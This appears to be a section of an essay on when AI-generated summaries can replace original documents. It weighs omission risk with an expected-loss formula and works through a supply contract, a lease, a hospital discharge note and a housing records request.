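The Home Office's experience suggests that telling people to read the original may not be enough. Asylum officials have that instruction, but they reported only a handful of bad summaries, while specialists found many more in a small sample. This is weak evidence about disclaimers, because some officials may have read every page and not bothered to report a poor summary.

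In an example from OpenAI, a user on a video call asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly, and their grip on the knife is loose. A good answer mentions the grip and recommends a video on knife handling. "You're going to hurt yourself holding the knife like that!" counts as a violation because it warns the user without giving any direction, and so does general advice to consult a professional. "Check important information" has much the same weakness, whereas "Read clause 4 before you give notice" gives the tenant a specific step to take.

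Even a specific warning doesn't help someone who can't act on it. A doctor can't check a note against a recording that the clinic has deleted, and an asylum claimant can't check a summary they aren't allowed to see. In those cases the critics are right. Their objection is also a reason for suppliers not to count a disclaimer as a safety measure, since a supplier that feels protected by one has less incentive to pay for a checker.

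### Four questions before condensing

The right response depends on how much an incomplete summary is likely to cost, which is roughly

expected loss = n × p × u × c

Here n is the number of items that matter, p is the chance that the summary loses a given item, u is the chance that the reader doesn't discover the loss in time, and c is the average cost when that happens. Four questions help estimate them.

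If the reader is going to read the full lease anyway, u is small and a plain summary is fine. A reader who has the original, enough time and some idea of where to look also has a lower u. The value of c depends on how much harm a missed item would do, including harm to other people. If the exact wording decides the outcome, an item that the summary alters is as bad as one that it drops, so p is higher than the omission rate alone would suggest.

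| Answers | Response |
|---|---|
| The reader will also read the original | Plain summary |
| The summary replaces the original, but a missed item would cost little | Summary with a completeness statement |
| The summary replaces the original, a missed item could be expensive, and the reader can check | The same, with the decisive clauses quoted and linked |
| The summary replaces the original, a missed item could be expensive, and the reader can't check | Full item list that someone has compared with the original |
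| Exact wording decides nearly everything, or the original is short | No shortening |

An assistant often won't know whether the person will also read the lease. It can ask or, if the person seems to want a quick reply, assume that they won't. If the assumption is wrong, the person loses only the minute it takes to skim a few quoted clauses.

### A contract with 40 duties

Suppose a small business receives a supply contract with 40 duties. It would take a manager three hours to read, at $150 an hour, and a summary saves nearly all of that, or about $450. The model has a 2% chance of losing each duty. One lost duty in ten costs the business $20,000, and the others turn out not to matter. If the manager relies entirely on the summary, the expected loss is

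40 × 0.02 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $1,600

The summary saves $450 but carries an expected loss of $1,600, so the manager should read the contract. If the omission rate were 0.4%, the expected loss would be $320 and the summary would be worth using. The saving equals the expected loss at an omission rate of about 0.56%.

Checking could also change the decision, but at the 2% rate the manager would have to catch about 72% of the lost duties to bring the expected loss down to $450, even ignoring the time spent checking. In one study, clinicians who had the source beside the summary caught about half of the omissions. If the manager did the same, the expected loss would still be nearly $800, so a completeness statement that only encouraged checking probably wouldn't be enough.

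Averages like these hide a good deal. Hardly any business would actually lose $320.

| | 2% omission rate | 0.4% omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,600 | $320 |
| Average result after saving $450 | Loses $1,150 | Gains $130 |
| Chance of at least one $20,000 loss, if losses are independent | 7.7% | 1.6% |

At the lower rate, about 62 of every 63 businesses save $450 and the other one loses $20,000 or more. A company that signs a thousand such contracts a year can treat the losses as a running cost and still save about $130,000 overall. A business that signs only one might not survive the loss, so its owner could reasonably spend the three hours to avoid that risk.

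The calculation also assumes that the model is no more likely to omit an expensive duty than a cheap one. If four of the 40 duties are expensive, and the model omits each of them 20% of the time but always keeps the other 36, its omission rate is still 2%, but the expected loss is $16,000. If it omits only cheap duties, the expected loss is zero. Models often drop unusual clauses, and those clauses often contain the expensive duties, so the actual expected loss may well be higher than $1,600.

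Quoting can therefore be good value. Reading a full item list might take the manager 40 minutes, or $100 of their time. If that cut the omission rate to 0.4%, the business would come out only about $30 ahead. Reading the four expensive clauses word for word might take ten minutes, or $25, and would remove nearly all of the expected loss, but someone has to know which four they are.

The result also depends on what would have happened without the summary. A tired manager who reads all 40 duties might overlook 1% of them, which would cost $800 on average, so the summary adds $800 to the expected loss instead of $1,600. A manager who would otherwise sign without reading anything misses all 40, for a loss of $80,000 by the same arithmetic. That figure is far too high, because anyone can guess that they have to pay for the goods. Even so, refusing to summarize could be the most expensive response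 for someone who was never going to read the contract.

The $20,000 cost may also fall on someone other than the business. If the summary omits a duty to keep customers' data secure, the customers could bear most of the cost. A manager who compares only the business's own savings and losses will then use the summary too readily.

### A lease

Take a tenant who is deciding whether to sign a lease and doesn't plan to read it. The summary replaces the original, and a missed item could cost several months' rent. But the tenant has the lease and can check it, and exact wording matters in only a few places. So the assistant should write a summary, quote the clauses on leaving early, subletting and money, and add a completeness statement like this one:

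> This summary is for a tenant deciding whether to sign. It covers rent, the deposit, repairs, subletting and ending the lease early. It leaves out the landlord's insurance (clause 14), the rules for the shared garden (clause 16) and the inventory (Schedule 3). Clause 11 refers to a Schedule 4 that wasn't in the file, so you'll need to ask the landlord for it. Before you give notice, it's important to read clause 4 and the definition of "rent" in Schedule 2, which the summary quotes in full. Housing law may give you rights that the lease doesn't mention. No person has checked this summary against the lease.

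Only the last two sentences would fit any lease. The tenant can learn from the others which pages to open and why. For example, a tenant with a dog and a small child can see that the garden rules were left out and decide to read them.

The same tenant may come back a year later and ask, "Can I leave in March?" The answer depends on a few words in the lease, so the assistant should quote clause 4 and the definition of rent rather than summarize the lease. It should also ask whether the tenant owes any rent or service charge, and work out the last date for giving notice.

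### A discharge note

A discharge note replaces hundreds of pages for the doctor who takes over, and a missed allergy or test result could be fatal. That doctor may have some access to the hospital's record but seldom has time to search it, and the patient may have no access at all. Judged by the four questions, the note needs a nearly complete list of items, at least for the parts that someone must act on.

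Declining to condense is unrealistic, because a doctor who receives the whole record will probably read very little of it. The hospital could instead divide the note into two parts, with a model writing the story of the stay in prose and software handling the rest. The software can copy medicines, doses and allergies from the hospital's systems, so that no model rewords them, and list each pending test with the person responsible for it. The doctor who signs the note then has a short list to check carefully, and a detail lost from the narrative is less likely to hurt anyone.

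Fixed headings serve as a completeness statement here. A doctor who later reads "Allergies: not discussed" knows to ask about them, whereas a missing heading gives no such prompt. "Allergies: none" should appear only if the patient said so or the record shows it. A model that fills the gap with "none" turns an omission into a dangerous hallucination.

A summary should also keep a plan's instructions as strong as they were in the original. When a hospital doctor has said that the patient must return immediately if the pain spreads, the patient's copy should use those words. A patient who doesn't like to make a fuss could read the shorter, friendlier "Return if you have concerns" and stay at home.

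### A records request

The tenant asked the housing association for seven things in a letter of about a page. The records team reads the condensed version instead of the letter, so an omitted item could lead to a missed deadline or a deleted recording. The tenant never sees the summary, so they can't correct it. The exact wording also matters, because the phrase "since 2024" determines how much of the rent account the team has to send.

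All of this argues against shortening the letter, and there's very little on the other side. A summary saves the team perhaps two minutes of reading, for a task that will take hours. The assistant should forward the letter whole and add a numbered list with the tenant's own words for each item:

1. "my rent account since January 2024"
2. "notes of every visit to the flat"
3. "the surveyor's report on the damp"
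4. "staff emails about the damp"
5. "recordings of my calls to the repairs line"
6. "your decision on my request to move"
7. "the names of any organizations you gave my data to"

The list is almost as long as the request, but the team can write "sent" or "none held" beside each line. The team could also send the list to the tenant when it acknowledges the letter. If the model had merged the recordings with the emails, the tenant, the only person certain to notice, would then see the mistake while the recordings still existed.

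A 12-page complaint is a harder case, because the staff who route complaints do need something short. The assistant can give them one line per grievance, with a page number, and attach the full letter. For the patient who wrote about a canceled appointment, a rude receptionist and test results sent to a neighbor, three lines would be enough to get the complaint to the privacy team as well as the bookings team.
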